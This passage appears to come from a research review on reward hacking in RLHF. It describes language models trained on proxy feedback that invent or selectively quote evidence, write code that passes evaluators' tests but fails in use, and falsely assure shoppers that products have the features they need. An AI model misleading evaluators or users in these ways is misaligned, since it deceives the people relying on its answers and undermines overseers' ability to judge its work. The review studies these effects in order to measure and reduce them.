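For programming, the researchers had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they observed how their evaluators checked programs and based a proxy reward on that. Because the evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, the proxy rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. The evaluators' verdicts correlated almost as strongly with this crude rule (0.59) as with one another (0.63), and less strongly with whether the program was actually correct (0.49).

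Llama 2 answered the reading questions and DeepSeek-Coder wrote the programs. Both models had about seven billion parameters, which was small even in 2024. Each model first learned to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning then raised its proxy score.

### How the evaluators worked

People made the final judgments. Wen and colleagues hired 45 readers through Upwork, a freelancing site, and kept the 35 who passed a trial round. All were native English speakers, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students. For programming, they kept 10 of 20 recruits, mainly computer science and electronic engineering students with Python experience.

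Readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. A 5,000-token passage takes about fifteen minutes to read at an ordinary pace, so they had to search for the relevant lines. Programmers had ten minutes and could write tests and run the code. Evaluators in both groups rated their confidence that the output was correct on a five-step scale from 0% to 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval. They earned more money for correct verdicts. They did not know whether an output came from the model before or after reinforcement learning, and nobody judged the same question twice. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task.

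### More approval, more mistakes

The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators judge correct. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training, which keeps the comparison fair.

| Setup | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
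| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three setups. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that treats the study as compelling evidence, reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points under the general reward model. Under the task-specific reward model, the evaluators ended up with an error rate of 58.5%, worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

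The figures also give a rough estimate of how approval of correct answers changed. Evaluators can err by approving a wrong answer or by rejecting a correct one. If about half the reading answers were correct both before and after training, the rise in approval minus the rise in errors equals the change in approval of correct answers. That approval fell by about ten points under the task-specific reward model and rose by about two under the general one. Training in the task-specific setup therefore seems to have made people worse at recognising both correct and wrong answers, rather than making every answer more convincing.

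Error rates rose for most evaluators, so a few gullible ones do not explain the result. The share whose error rate rose was 71% in reading under the task-specific reward model, 76% in reading under the general one, and 90% in programming. Lack of effort does not explain it either, because readers used the full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

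### What made wrong outputs convincing

In the reading task, both versions of the model invented evidence. Evaluators often found the earlier version's inventions irrelevant or nonsensical, while the trained version's looked like proper support. The trained version also quoted real lines selectively, which is harder to catch because the quotations are in the passage. The earlier version sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, while the trained version kept to one side and made subtler errors of reasoning. Evaluators were more often completely confident that a wrong answer was right when it came from the trained version.

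After training, the model's programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so evaluators relied on running tests instead of following the logic. Incorrect programs from the trained model could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, whereas those from the earlier version typically failed the first. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the earlier version's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test. The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

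All of this can happen even if nothing inside the model distinguishes its wrong answers from its right ones. Wen and colleagues tried to detect the trained model's incorrect programs from its internal activations. Their method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on their own model. They conclude that detectors built for deliberate sabotage may miss unintended sophistry. But such a detector would also do poorly if the model's activations didn't differ between correct and incorrect programs.

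### Training on true correctness

As a control, the researchers trained the models on true correctness, rewarding the reading model only for the right answer and the programming model only for a program that passed every test. People then evaluated 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness improved, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate grew much less than under the proxies. In programming, the evaluators became more confident and their confidence matched the facts better.

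In the programming half of this control, the same kind of training with a complete set of tests had a much smaller side effect, which points to the incomplete proxy as the cause. The reading half is weaker evidence, because the reward depended only on the chosen answer, not on the argument for it. Evaluators generally found these arguments unconvincing and often answered that they were unsure. We cannot tell from this whether rewarding both truth and good arguments would have made the remaining errors more persuasive.

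### What the replication attempt found

Chandna and colleagues had intended to build on the experiment and began by running its published code. One of the three, Carroll, also worked on the booking-assistant study by Williams and colleagues. All three accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that this experiment shows much about how strongly that incentive affects models in ordinary training on annotators' judgments.

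A replication using roughly the original setup and the general reward model reproduced the training result, with the proxy score rising while accuracy fell slightly. But the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The published starting model already chose B on 88.5% of questions, which the original researchers had not known.

Looking for the cause, the three found that during training the code cut each story to 482 tokens before giving it to the model. They showed GPT-4o the full and shortened stories and asked whether the question could still be answered from the shortened text. GPT-4o estimated that for 86–88% of the stories it could not. The model being trained still had to pick an answer and argue for it, with no option to reply that the text didn't contain the answer, which would usually have been the honest reply.

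The two reward models scored each answer and its argument without the story, seeing only the question and the two options for context, so they could not identify and penalise invented quotations. The task-specific reward model had also learned from examples without the stories. Human judges in the earlier study that supplied its training data lacked the full story too, but they had other help, such as a tool that confirmed whether a quotation was real.

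The original paper's appendix gives a partial hint of this. Its table of training data lists the task-specific reward model's inputs as the question, options, answer and argument, with no passage. But the table also lists no passage for the language model, which did receive a shortened one, so a reader could easily have taken the omission for shorthand. The paper does not mention that the code shortened the stories.

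### What changed with the full story

Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the language model and the general reward model. This required a newer model, Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, because Llama 2 can read at most 4,096 tokens. They also had the model reason before answering, and their prompts described a checker that labels every quotation as verified or unverified.

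With these changes, the proxy score and accuracy rose together. Accuracy went from 49% before reinforcement learning to 72% after it, whereas in the original experiment it went from about 52% to about 50%. During training, measured accuracy began at 36%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Early replies sometimes ran out of space before reaching an answer, so part of the rise on the training curve may reflect the model learning to finish its replies, though 72% is still well above chance.

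Next, the researchers again omitted some stories and shortened others, but kept the newer model and the new prompts. Accuracy remained close to chance, but it no longer fell as the proxy score rose. This complicates their claim that the missing information entirely explains the original pattern, because the fall in accuracy disappeared while the information was still missing. The newer model, the reasoning step or the labels on quotations may have caused the change, but the researchers did not test these separately.

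The result also depends on a narrow definition of reward hacking. Chandna and colleagues define it as a rise in the proxy with a fall in true accuracy. Wen and colleagues claimed more broadly that approval rises much more than accuracy does. A model whose accuracy stays near chance while its arguments become more appealing would still fit that claim, and only human evaluators could show whether this happened.

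Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or retrain with the task-specific reward model, which they argue has the same fault because it also lacked the story. Each run took eight specialised processors about three days, and their academic budget was tight.

They also did not repeat the programming training, but they did inspect the training code. It cut off the problem description in roughly 30–35% of cases and limited each program to 384 tokens. The token limit could reward dense code, which might account for some of the loss of readability. Still, they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the programming result.

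### Is time-limited supervision realistic?

According to Chandna and colleagues, the original authors replied that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design, because realistic human evaluation involves limited information. A person with little time cannot check every answer against a long article, and a reward model that isn't given the article simulates that person. They added that they neither told the model to deceive nor explicitly rewarded deception, and that popular training software often shortens long texts. They stand by their claim that the sophistry was unintended, but accept that intention is a matter of degree and that others may draw the line elsewhere.

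The reply's defense of the reward model is stronger than the critics allow. The evaluators had the passage open and were paid for accuracy, yet after three minutes they were wrong about 41–43% of the starting model's answers, which is only a little better than guessing. A reward model that cannot read the passage is therefore perhaps not very different from a hurried reader. But a hurried reader can still look up a suspicious quotation and may catch a model that invents many of them, which the reward model could never do.

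The reply is a much weaker justification for shortening the story given to the language model, because that limits what the model can know rather than what the judge can check in the time available. A developer who wants correct answers about a document would give the model the whole document. Other developers may well make the same mistake, but that would not make the result a general consequence of human feedback.

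### Accuracy and persuasive errors

Shapira and colleagues' proof that training amplifies whatever correlates with reward helps explain both experiments. If the reward model cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones, correctness correlates little with the score, and training barely changes it. A convincing style still raises the score, so training makes it more common.

An example with invented numbers shows how access to the story changes the outcome. Suppose half of a starting model's answers are correct, and a fifth of its arguments contain an impressive quotation, whether the answer is right or wrong. Evaluators approve 75% of wrong answers with such a quotation and 40% of those without one. The reward model gives one point for the quotation and, if it can read the story, another for a correct answer. At an optimization pressure of β = 2, the formula for ideal training gives the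 following results.

| Model | Correct answers | Wrong answers that evaluators approve | Share of all answers both wrong and approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 47% | 24% |
| Trained without the story | 50% | 63% | 31% |
| Trained with the story | 88% | 63% | 7% |

With the story, the model makes far fewer mistakes, so people approve far fewer wrong answers in total, but the remaining mistakes are just as persuasive as before. The rise in accuracy that Chandna and colleagues found therefore does not imply a lower false positive rate, which they did not measure. A reward model with access to the story might also penalise invented quotations, which would also lower the false positive rate. Their labels on quotations make this plausible.

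For users, the number of wrong answers they accept matters more than the share of wrong answers that are persuasive. A model that is persuasively wrong 12% of the time does less damage than one that is wrong half the time. But users who have learned to trust the more accurate model may check it less, making its errors harder to catch.

### How much of the result survives

People approved more of the trained models' wrong outputs in three setups. That result still stands, and no replication has contradicted it. The experiment also supports the claim that when the reward is assigned without a way to check the facts and the model is unlikely to find them, training can produce errors that mislead people who have the facts in front of them.

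The claim that standard preference training teaches models to give wrong answers that evaluators approve is now much weaker for the reading task. Accuracy rose when the model and the general reward model could both read the story, as developers would usually want. The effects of about 24 points on the false positive rate are probably a poor guide to what happens in a sound training run.

The programming result is better supported, because most problem descriptions were complete and the control with all the tests behaved differently. The proxy also reasonably imitated what the evaluators did. But the result applies to a reward based on two easy tests, and a developer can add more tests with little effort. Where developers already train on larger test suites, the remaining danger is a program that passes every test and still fails in use.

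### Newer models and later tests

Nobody appears to have repeated the whole experiment with a newer model and human evaluators. The closest studies each cover part of it. *The Policy Cliff* interprets the original numbers but adds no new human data, while *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF increased both top ratings and misleading language.

Fake citations offer a similar test, since a made-up reference looks as good as a real one until somebody checks it. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions about American case law, scientific papers and medicine to twelve openly available models, ranging from base models to finished assistants. Some questions had well-known sources, some had obscure ones, and others had no correct source. The fabrication rate rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after further training.

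Asking for citations raised fabrication sharply in the models with further training, but not in the base models. The effect was 47.8 percentage points larger in the further-trained models. Asking for a longer answer did not have the same effect, so verbosity alone does not explain the increase. Naboulsi also trained a simple preference model on surface features of citations, without labels showing which ones were real. It scored the further-trained models' output higher 86% of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations. Like the reward models in the reading task, it could not verify the content it scored.

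Naboulsi had predicted that further training would increase fabrication most where it was most tempting, but this did not happen, even after he added three more models. He concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven. A model that has learned to follow instructions may instead supply references because the user asked for them. The training stages he compared include imitation of examples as well as preference training, and he did not change the reward during training. No human raters took part, so the study measures how often models fabricate citations, not how often people believe them.

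Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, used people and a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini. They gave the model four sets of instructions, which ranged from putting accuracy first to agreeing with the user even against the facts. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the version without special instructions 59.6%, and the most agreeable version 8.7%.

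In one study, 200 people then discussed policy questions with one of these versions. In another, 198 other people used one for feedback on their emails. Participants rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. They also trusted it less than the version without special instructions. The quality of the final emails and how often people changed their opinions did not differ significantly between versions.

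This supports the concern that a newer model can receive lower ratings when it becomes more accurate. But the most agreeable version was not rated significantly higher than the ordinary one, so approval did not simply rise with sycophancy. Naveed and Fain changed the instructions rather than the training. Their participants also did not judge whether particular answers were correct, so the study provides no false positive rate to compare with the original 65% or 70%.

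### Rater error, with one harder case

Approving a wrong answer in these tasks is rater error, because readers without a time limit had already established the correct choice, and a program either passes all the tests or does not. An evaluator who learned that a quotation was invented, or saw a program fail, would have a clear reason to withdraw approval. The first of the four tests is whether better information removes the reward, and it suggests that this case is not borderline persuasion. The replication attempt partially ran that test, using a reward model instead of human raters, and the added information redirected training toward correct answers.

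In the programming results, errors that evaluators readily noticed gave way to errors that they missed. This resembles boundary-seeking only superficially, because the boundary was the limit of what a person can find in ten minutes. The standard for a correct program was clear, and more time or more tests would reveal the errors.

Selective quotation is a harder case because anyone who argues for an answer has to choose some evidence and leave out the rest, and informed readers may disagree about when that choice becomes misleading. Wen and colleagues asked their evaluators only whether an output was correct, so they have no data on how people would judge the argument. Their measures would count an invented quotation as a success if it supported the right answer and the evaluator approved, although the evaluator would have believed the answer for a false reason.

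## Whether raters stand by their own preference judgments

Most preference ratings can't be checked as clearly as a program, which can be run to see whether it fails. The claim that a rater would reject a reply on reflection assumes that the rater has a considered verdict that differs from the quick one. Several experiments from 2026 suggest that people don't always have such a verdict, although the experiments measure different things and some of their headline figures are easy to misread.

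### A swapped choice

Psychologists call it choice blindness when people fail to notice that someone has replaced their choice with the alternative. In the original 2005 experiment, people chose between pictures of faces, and the experimenters secretly swapped some of the choices. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and they gave detailed reasons for choices they hadn't made.

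In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tried the same trick on preference labels. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of replies from Anthropic's public preference data. In four of the 20 comparisons, the next page showed the reply they had rejected, described it as their choice, and asked why they had preferred it. They pointed out 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four. One participant chose a reply that linked Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. When shown the rejected reply, which calls Lucifer himself a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

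The reasons people wrote suggest their preferences were more stable than the 9% figure implies. Wu used language models to sort the 200 justifications and checked the results by hand. Only 42 matched the swapped-in reply, while 69 described something in the reply the person had originally chosen. Another 71, such as "Good response. I like it", were too vague to match either, and the remaining 18 pointed out the swap. Some participants may also have noticed a swap without objecting, since nine who flagged none described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards.

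Noticing a swap depended mostly on attention and memory, because the page showed one reply by itself with no label. Participants were not asked to choose again, and someone who missed a swap might still make the original choice if asked later. Ordinary labelling platforms don't swap choices, so they record the label the rater gave. The 91% of swaps that participants missed is therefore not an estimate of how many preference labels are wrong.

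Wu cites earlier studies in which people who defended a choice that had been swapped for their own later leaned toward it, both when choosing faces and when stating how they would vote. Asking raters for reasons can therefore create a preference as well as reveal one.

Language models that stand in for raters have a related weakness. Wu calmly told fifteen models that they had preferred the reply they had actually rejected. Nine almost always corrected the error while their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. When the conversation included only their choice, without the reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%, though six models still corrected it nearly every time. Models gave way much more often to open pressure than to a false claim. When the experimenter correctly stated a model's choice but urged it to reconsider, the median model gave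 way 91.4% of the time.

### Corrupted labels and the accuracy check

Wu also trained two reward models, one with 86 million parameters and one with two billion, on the same public data after randomly reversing some of the labels. Developers usually check a reward model by its accuracy, the share of unseen pairs in which it scores the annotators' preferred reply higher. The smaller model's accuracy started at about 67%.

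| Labels reversed | Fall in accuracy | Pairs on which the model's choice changed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

With 10% of labels reversed, the model changed its choice on about one pair in nine. About 6% of pairs went from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right, so accuracy barely changed. Some of these changes would probably occur in any retraining, even on clean labels.

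Accuracy also ignores how far apart two scores are. Suppose raters prefer reply A to reply B with probability p, and someone then reverses a random share s of the labels. The recorded preference becomes

0.5 + (1 − 2s)(p − 0.5)

If the preference for A over B (p) is 80% and 30% of labels are reversed (s), the recorded preference for A is 62%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, A's lead over B falls from 1.39 points to 0.49. A still scores higher, so the accuracy check counts the pair as correct. In Wu's experiment, the average lead halved when about 16% of labels were wrong for the smaller model and about 33% for the larger one.

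A smaller lead doesn't always mean a worse reward model. If raters really do contradict themselves that often, a smaller lead describes their preferences correctly. Wu therefore tested selection directly, using each reward model to choose the best of up to 64 drafts and scoring the chosen drafts with the model trained on clean labels. Selection helped less as corruption increased and didn't help at all at 50% corruption, even though the scores each corrupted model gave its own choices kept rising with the number of drafts.

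This confirms that a rising reward score is poor evidence of improvement, but the case against accuracy checks is weaker than Wu suggests. At 50% the labels are random and accuracy falls to chance, which any developer would notice. The dangerous range is roughly 10–30%, where accuracy falls by a few points and a developer without a clean model for comparison can't detect the drop. A reward model trained on the same data also judged the winning drafts, so the test measures loss of agreement with that model, not with people.

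When Wu reversed the 30% of labels where the reward model scored the two replies closest together, the signal nearly vanished. Reversing the 30% with the largest score gaps did far less damage. This could be a problem because people are probably least reliable on close calls. However, reversing every close label is more like a consistent bias than like doubt, since an unsure rater picks each reply about half the time.

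### The same rater, asked again

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured stability more directly by asking a small group to judge the same replies twice. Participants compared two replies to a question from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to personal details about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same reply in 68% of cases. The figure was 74% when they had first called that reply "much better" and 59% when their preference had been slight, though with only 29 comparisons the 59% is indistinguishable from chance.

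The 32% of judgments that changed could include moves to "about the same" as well as reversals. The 68% that held is roughly what one would expect from a rater who picks a usual favourite four times in five, because two independent choices would then match 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. On that reading, most judgments reflect a real preference and about a fifth are slips. In response, the researchers trained their reward model only on strong preferences.

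How consistently raters answer also depends on what they are asked. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two replies were, and their ratings were highly consistent when they saw the same pair again later in reversed order. Similarity is a narrower question than which reply is better, and judging it doesn't require weighing warmth against accuracy.

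In PRISM, a dataset in which people scored models' replies, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases where one person had scored the same reply to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. One annotator scored the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another. The researchers judged that in 25 of the 44 cases, including the greeting, the annotator had no preference, and that in 14 the annotator had constructed one on the spot. In the Kanye example, the same answer can seem balanced or evasive depending on what the reader has in mind.

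The researchers selected these 44 cases because they were inconsistent, so the cases can't show how common inconsistency is. The paper's wider counts, which include similar as well as identical items, don't establish this either. For PRISM, the main text reports inconsistency in 20% of pairs, while a robustness check reports about 55%. The sorting into types also depends on the researchers' view of what a person could plausibly care about.

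### How many harm labels changed

The best-known figure from Ghafouri and colleagues is that filtering out inconsistent annotators reverses the majority's harm label on 18.6% of prompts. This figure comes from a different dataset, introduced in *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100.

No one in that dataset rated the same prompt twice, so to measure inconsistency, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variation expected in a random sample of the same number of that person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means knowing the theme barely helps predict the person's ratings, and a low ratio means the person rates prompts within a theme similarly.

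To see the effect on majority labels, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the five rated it above 50. Drawing from only the more consistent half of annotators, instead of from all of them, reversed 17 of 150 labels (11.3%). Drawing from only the less consistent half reversed 11. The published figure of 18.6% would fit if the researchers added the two counts, or if only about 91 prompts had a usable theme. In either case, the filter removes half of the annotators, not just a few unreliable ones.

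A more basic problem with the measure is that Li and colleagues deliberately wrote prompts at many levels of harm. The same theme could include asking how predators win children's trust in order to protect a child and asking in order to exploit one. An annotator who sensibly rates the first 20 and the second 95 would count as inconsistent under the ratio, while someone who rates everything about children at 90 would look reliable. The more "consistent" half also gave ratings 13 points higher on average, so some labels may have reversed because that half was stricter rather than more stable. Repeating the analysis with random halves of the annotators would show how many labels change by chance.

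Comparing ratings of prompts that make the same request in different words gives better evidence of instability. In 16.7% of 281 such comparisons, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request to override a nuclear reactor's controls at 100 and a reworded version at 0. These comparisons cover only three pairs of prompts, though, and people were rating requests rather than choosing between replies.

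### Noise that averages out and leans that don't

Random errors and a shared bias can look identical in a single label, but they affect training differently. If raters are evenly split between two replies and each sometimes presses the wrong button, more labels bring the recorded preference closer to 50%, and neither reply gains an advantage. If raters share a bias toward one reply, more labels measure that bias more precisely but don't remove it.

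Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, work this out for raters under strain. They write the recorded preference as

p₀ + fδ

where p₀ is the ordinary preference, f is the share of labels that strained raters give, and δ is how far strain shifts those raters' choices. If a fifth of labels come from strained raters who lean 15 points further toward a validating reply, an even split becomes 53%. That gives the reply a lead of 0.12 points, which at an optimization pressure of β = 4 would multiply its odds by about 1.6.

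These values are illustrative, and the paper proposes a hypothesis and an audit, not a finding. It suggests that people who spend long periods labelling distressing material may come to prefer replies that offer immediate, unconditional comfort. Most of the evidence of strain comes from content moderation. The most direct test would be to check whether preferences drift as exposure accumulates, but only developers and their contractors hold the necessary records. *It's Up to Interpretation* reports that emotional states change preferences in ways that standard agreement checks can't distinguish from random noise, but its annotators were language models given different emotional states, not people.

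Better evidence that raters lean consistently in one direction comes from their traits and from how the question is presented. Li and colleagues found that people who had met more toxic content online rated prompts as more harmful, while more educated people rated them as less harmful. Such traits alone explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) reports human studies on whether developers can influence the preferences people express, and Wu cites it as evidence that simple changes to wording or display can do so. Every rater on a platform sees the same instructions, so any bias they introduce wouldn't average out.

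Noise can also let a weaker preference outweigh a stronger one if it affects the stronger one more. Suppose an accurate reply beats an inaccurate one 80% of the time, a lead of 1.39 points, and flattery is worth 0.6 points. A plain, accurate reply then outscores a flattering, inaccurate one. Now suppose accuracy is hard to judge, so 30% of those judgments are reversed, while everyone notices flattery. The lead for accuracy drops to 0.49 points, and the flattering reply wins even though no rater values flattery more than before.

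### What a second look could establish

A study of whether raters reject replies they earlier approved has to allow for people who would have changed their answer anyway. Suppose raters withdraw 50 of 100 approvals after learning new facts. If they would have withdrawn 32 just from seeing the replies again, the facts account for only 18. Some approvals are mistakes, so a second rating will tend to produce withdrawals even if nobody has learned anything. A fair test would have two groups rate the replies again, give only one group the new facts, and compare how many approvals each withdraws. The same control matters for studies of hindsight feedback.

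Neither repeated-rating study gave people extra time or new facts about the replies they had already judged. The closest substitute is a comparison between two groups of people in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024). Highly educated annotators with several rounds of training and annotators from the general public judged the same 209 pairs of replies on subjects such as general knowledge, logic and mathematics. The groups agreed on 70% of pairs and gave opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. On the rest, one group saw a difference and the other saw none. Expertise rarely reversed a verdict, but these subjects mostly have right answers, and the test didn't concern influence on the reader.

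People may disagree more on subjective requests. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined 10,000 pairs of replies with four annotations each and found that annotators disagreed about the better reply in about 39% of them, even after excluding pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. However, people can disagree without any of them being unsure.

Unstable ratings mainly make rater error harder to measure. The washing-machine buyer who learns about the spare parts has a reason to withdraw approval, even if their ratings are usually erratic. Researchers could use repeated ratings and a control group to measure how often such facts change raters' verdicts.

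The claim about reflection is weaker when the rater's verdict changes with what they have in mind, even though the facts stay the same. Someone might call the remark about the sale ending tonight helpful after thinking about their own indecision, but pushy after thinking about the shop's commission. Neither verdict is clearly the considered one, and asking for reasons may strengthen whichever one the rater reached first. It would be wrong to conclude that a rater who approved of the remark really disapproved of it.

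Such wavering fits the definition of a borderline case, but it is evidence of one only if the same people waver less about replies that are clearly fair or clearly manipulative. The annotator who scored a greeting 10, 50 and 100 also wavered, over a reply that raises no real question of fairness.

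## A simulated shopping assistant rated before and after the outcome is known

A second rating can show that the first was mistaken only if the rater has learned something in between. In two linked studies led by Kaiqu Liang at Princeton, raters learn whether the product they bought has the feature they asked for. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained one shopping assistant on ratings that customers gave before they knew this and another on ratings that they gave afterwards. *Machine Bullshit*, by most of the same researchers, examines how training on the earlier ratings affected the assistant's claims. Liang and colleagues published *RLHS* in a conference collection in July 2026, but the assistants are Llama 2 and Llama 3 models from 2023 and 2024, with seven or eight billion parameters.

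### The shop

Each scenario offers three versions of one product, such as three televisions. The assistant has a table that lists eight features for each version and marks each feature as present, absent or "not specified". The customer sees only the prices, and in some scenarios not even those. The customer has one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution, and must ask the assistant about it before choosing one of the three or buying nothing.

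The researchers score each result by what they call true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying an item without the required feature scores −1. Buying a suitable item scores the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid. Paying $1,860 for an 8K television when the cheapest 8K set costs $1,438 therefore scores 0.77.

In training, a larger model (Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters) played the customer. It talked to the assistants of two stores, decided what to buy and chose the store with the more satisfactory service. Each assistant learned from 10,000 such comparisons. The researchers used two training methods. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains the assistant against a reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the assistant without a reward model, adjusting it directly to favour the preferred conversations over the rejected ones.

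To check the simulated customer against people, Liang and colleagues had 30 participants judge each of ten scenarios. The model's preferred store matched the majority's choice in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. The ten store matches are not conclusive, because a model with a true match rate of 74% would match the majority in all ten about one time in twenty.

### Why a later rating changes the reward

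A customer who rates the service right after the conversation has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the assistant has just influenced that guess. Liang and colleagues call this guess a foresight value. With hindsight feedback, the customer makes the same decision but learns the outcome before rating. The assistant's reply still influences what the customer buys, but the rating is no longer based on a guess that the assistant influenced.

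An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose the cheapest television has no stated resolution, and 30% of such sets turn out to be 8K. If the assistant says the set is 8K, the customer is 90% sure it is and buys it. If the assistant says it doesn't know, the customer buys nothing.

| Reply | Utility the customer expects | Average utility after the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| "It has 8K" | 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8 | 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 |
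| "The resolution isn't specified" | 0 | 0 |

If ratings follow these values, ideal training at an optimization pressure of β = 2 multiplies the odds of the false assurance by about 5 when customers rate immediately and by about 0.45 when they rate after the outcome is known.

Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and letting people suffer bad ones would be unethical, so Liang and colleagues have a language model, which they call a world model, simulate what happens after the purchase. The simulation need not be very accurate as long as the world model doesn't read the conversation, because then the assistant's reply cannot influence its mistakes. The researchers tested this by replacing the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the small model underlying the assistant itself. Under PPO, average utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, while training on immediate ratings gave −0.71.

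They also prove that a longer wait makes the rating more reliable. If rewards lose value by a factor γ at each step and the customer rates after N steps, what remains unseen can change the comparison between two assistants by at most

γ^(N+1) × (range of one step's reward) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and a range of 1, the bound is 9 for an immediate rating, about 3.1 after ten steps and 0.05 after fifty. The proof assumes that customers correctly judge everything that has happened so far.

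In practice, hindsight removes only part of the reward for misleading customers, because the customer may not learn everything that matters. In one of the paper's examples, a customer wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The assistant trained with partial hindsight, which reveals only some of the facts, replies that only the $950 model has adjustable racks, although the $770 model has them too. A customer who buys the $950 model and then learns only that it has adjustable racks has no reason to complain.

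### Satisfaction and utility in the simulation

An earlier version of the paper, *RLHS* (2025), gives the averages for Llama 2 under three kinds of feedback. In oracle hindsight, the simulated customer learned all the available facts about the outcome before judging. Both measures run from −1 to 1.

| Feedback in training | Satisfaction (PPO) | Utility (PPO) | Satisfaction (DPO) | Utility (DPO) |
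|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Oracle hindsight | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.23 |

An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something without the one feature they needed, since no other outcome has a negative score. They were still almost perfectly satisfied. During training on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while utility fell. The lower satisfaction in the hindsight rows doesn't necessarily mean worse service, because a customer who hears that no television in the shop has 8K will be less pleased than one who wrongly believes that two do.

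Liang and colleagues found the same pattern when the assistant recommended restaurants and online courses. Training on immediate ratings in the shop mainly taught the assistant to mislead shoppers, and had a smaller effect on unrelated tasks. Llama 3's accuracy at recognising invented answers fell from 57% to 50% on one benchmark, and its average score on another set of hallucination tests fell only from 0.44 to 0.43. Hindsight training raised both figures, to 58% and 0.50.

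### Two hundred human shoppers

The researchers next tested two versions of Llama 3 on 200 people. Both were trained with DPO, one on immediate ratings and the other on partial hindsight. In each of ten scenarios, ten people used one assistant and ten used the other. Participants could ask about the required feature or the price, and the page showed a reply the assistant had generated beforehand. After deciding whether to buy, they rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement, while non-buyers learned nothing new. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item. The researchers used these choices to calculate the regret rate.

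| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who collected only the first rating could not have told these assistants apart. The first rating did not correlate significantly with utility for the assistant trained on immediate ratings, but it did for the other assistant.

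The fall from 3.74 to 2.65 is the most direct evidence so far of rejection on reflection. The other assistant's users serve as a partial control group. Their average barely moved, so asking a second time doesn't by itself lower ratings. But many of them had just received good news about their purchase, which could have hidden a small decline. Non-buyers would make a better control group, but the published averages combine them with buyers.

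The setting also made regret easier, because participants were told what to want, spent no money and could return the item with a click. Someone who has actually bought a television may find reasons to like it. The training data came entirely from the simulated customer, not from these 200 people, and the simulated customer gave higher ratings. In *Machine Bullshit*, it gave a perfect 5 to more than 80% of replies after the model was trained on immediate ratings, whereas the human average was 3.74.

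### Claims about missing features

*Machine Bullshit* tested what the assistant had learned to tell people by changing one fact in each of 1,200 scenarios. The researchers made three copies of each scenario. The assistant's table listed the cheapest item as having the required feature in one copy, listed it as lacking the feature in another, and left the feature unspecified in the third. The incentive to mislead is strongest for the cheapest item, because customers are happiest when they find the feature at the lowest price. A language model then classified each reply as claiming that the item had the feature, denying it or expressing uncertainty.

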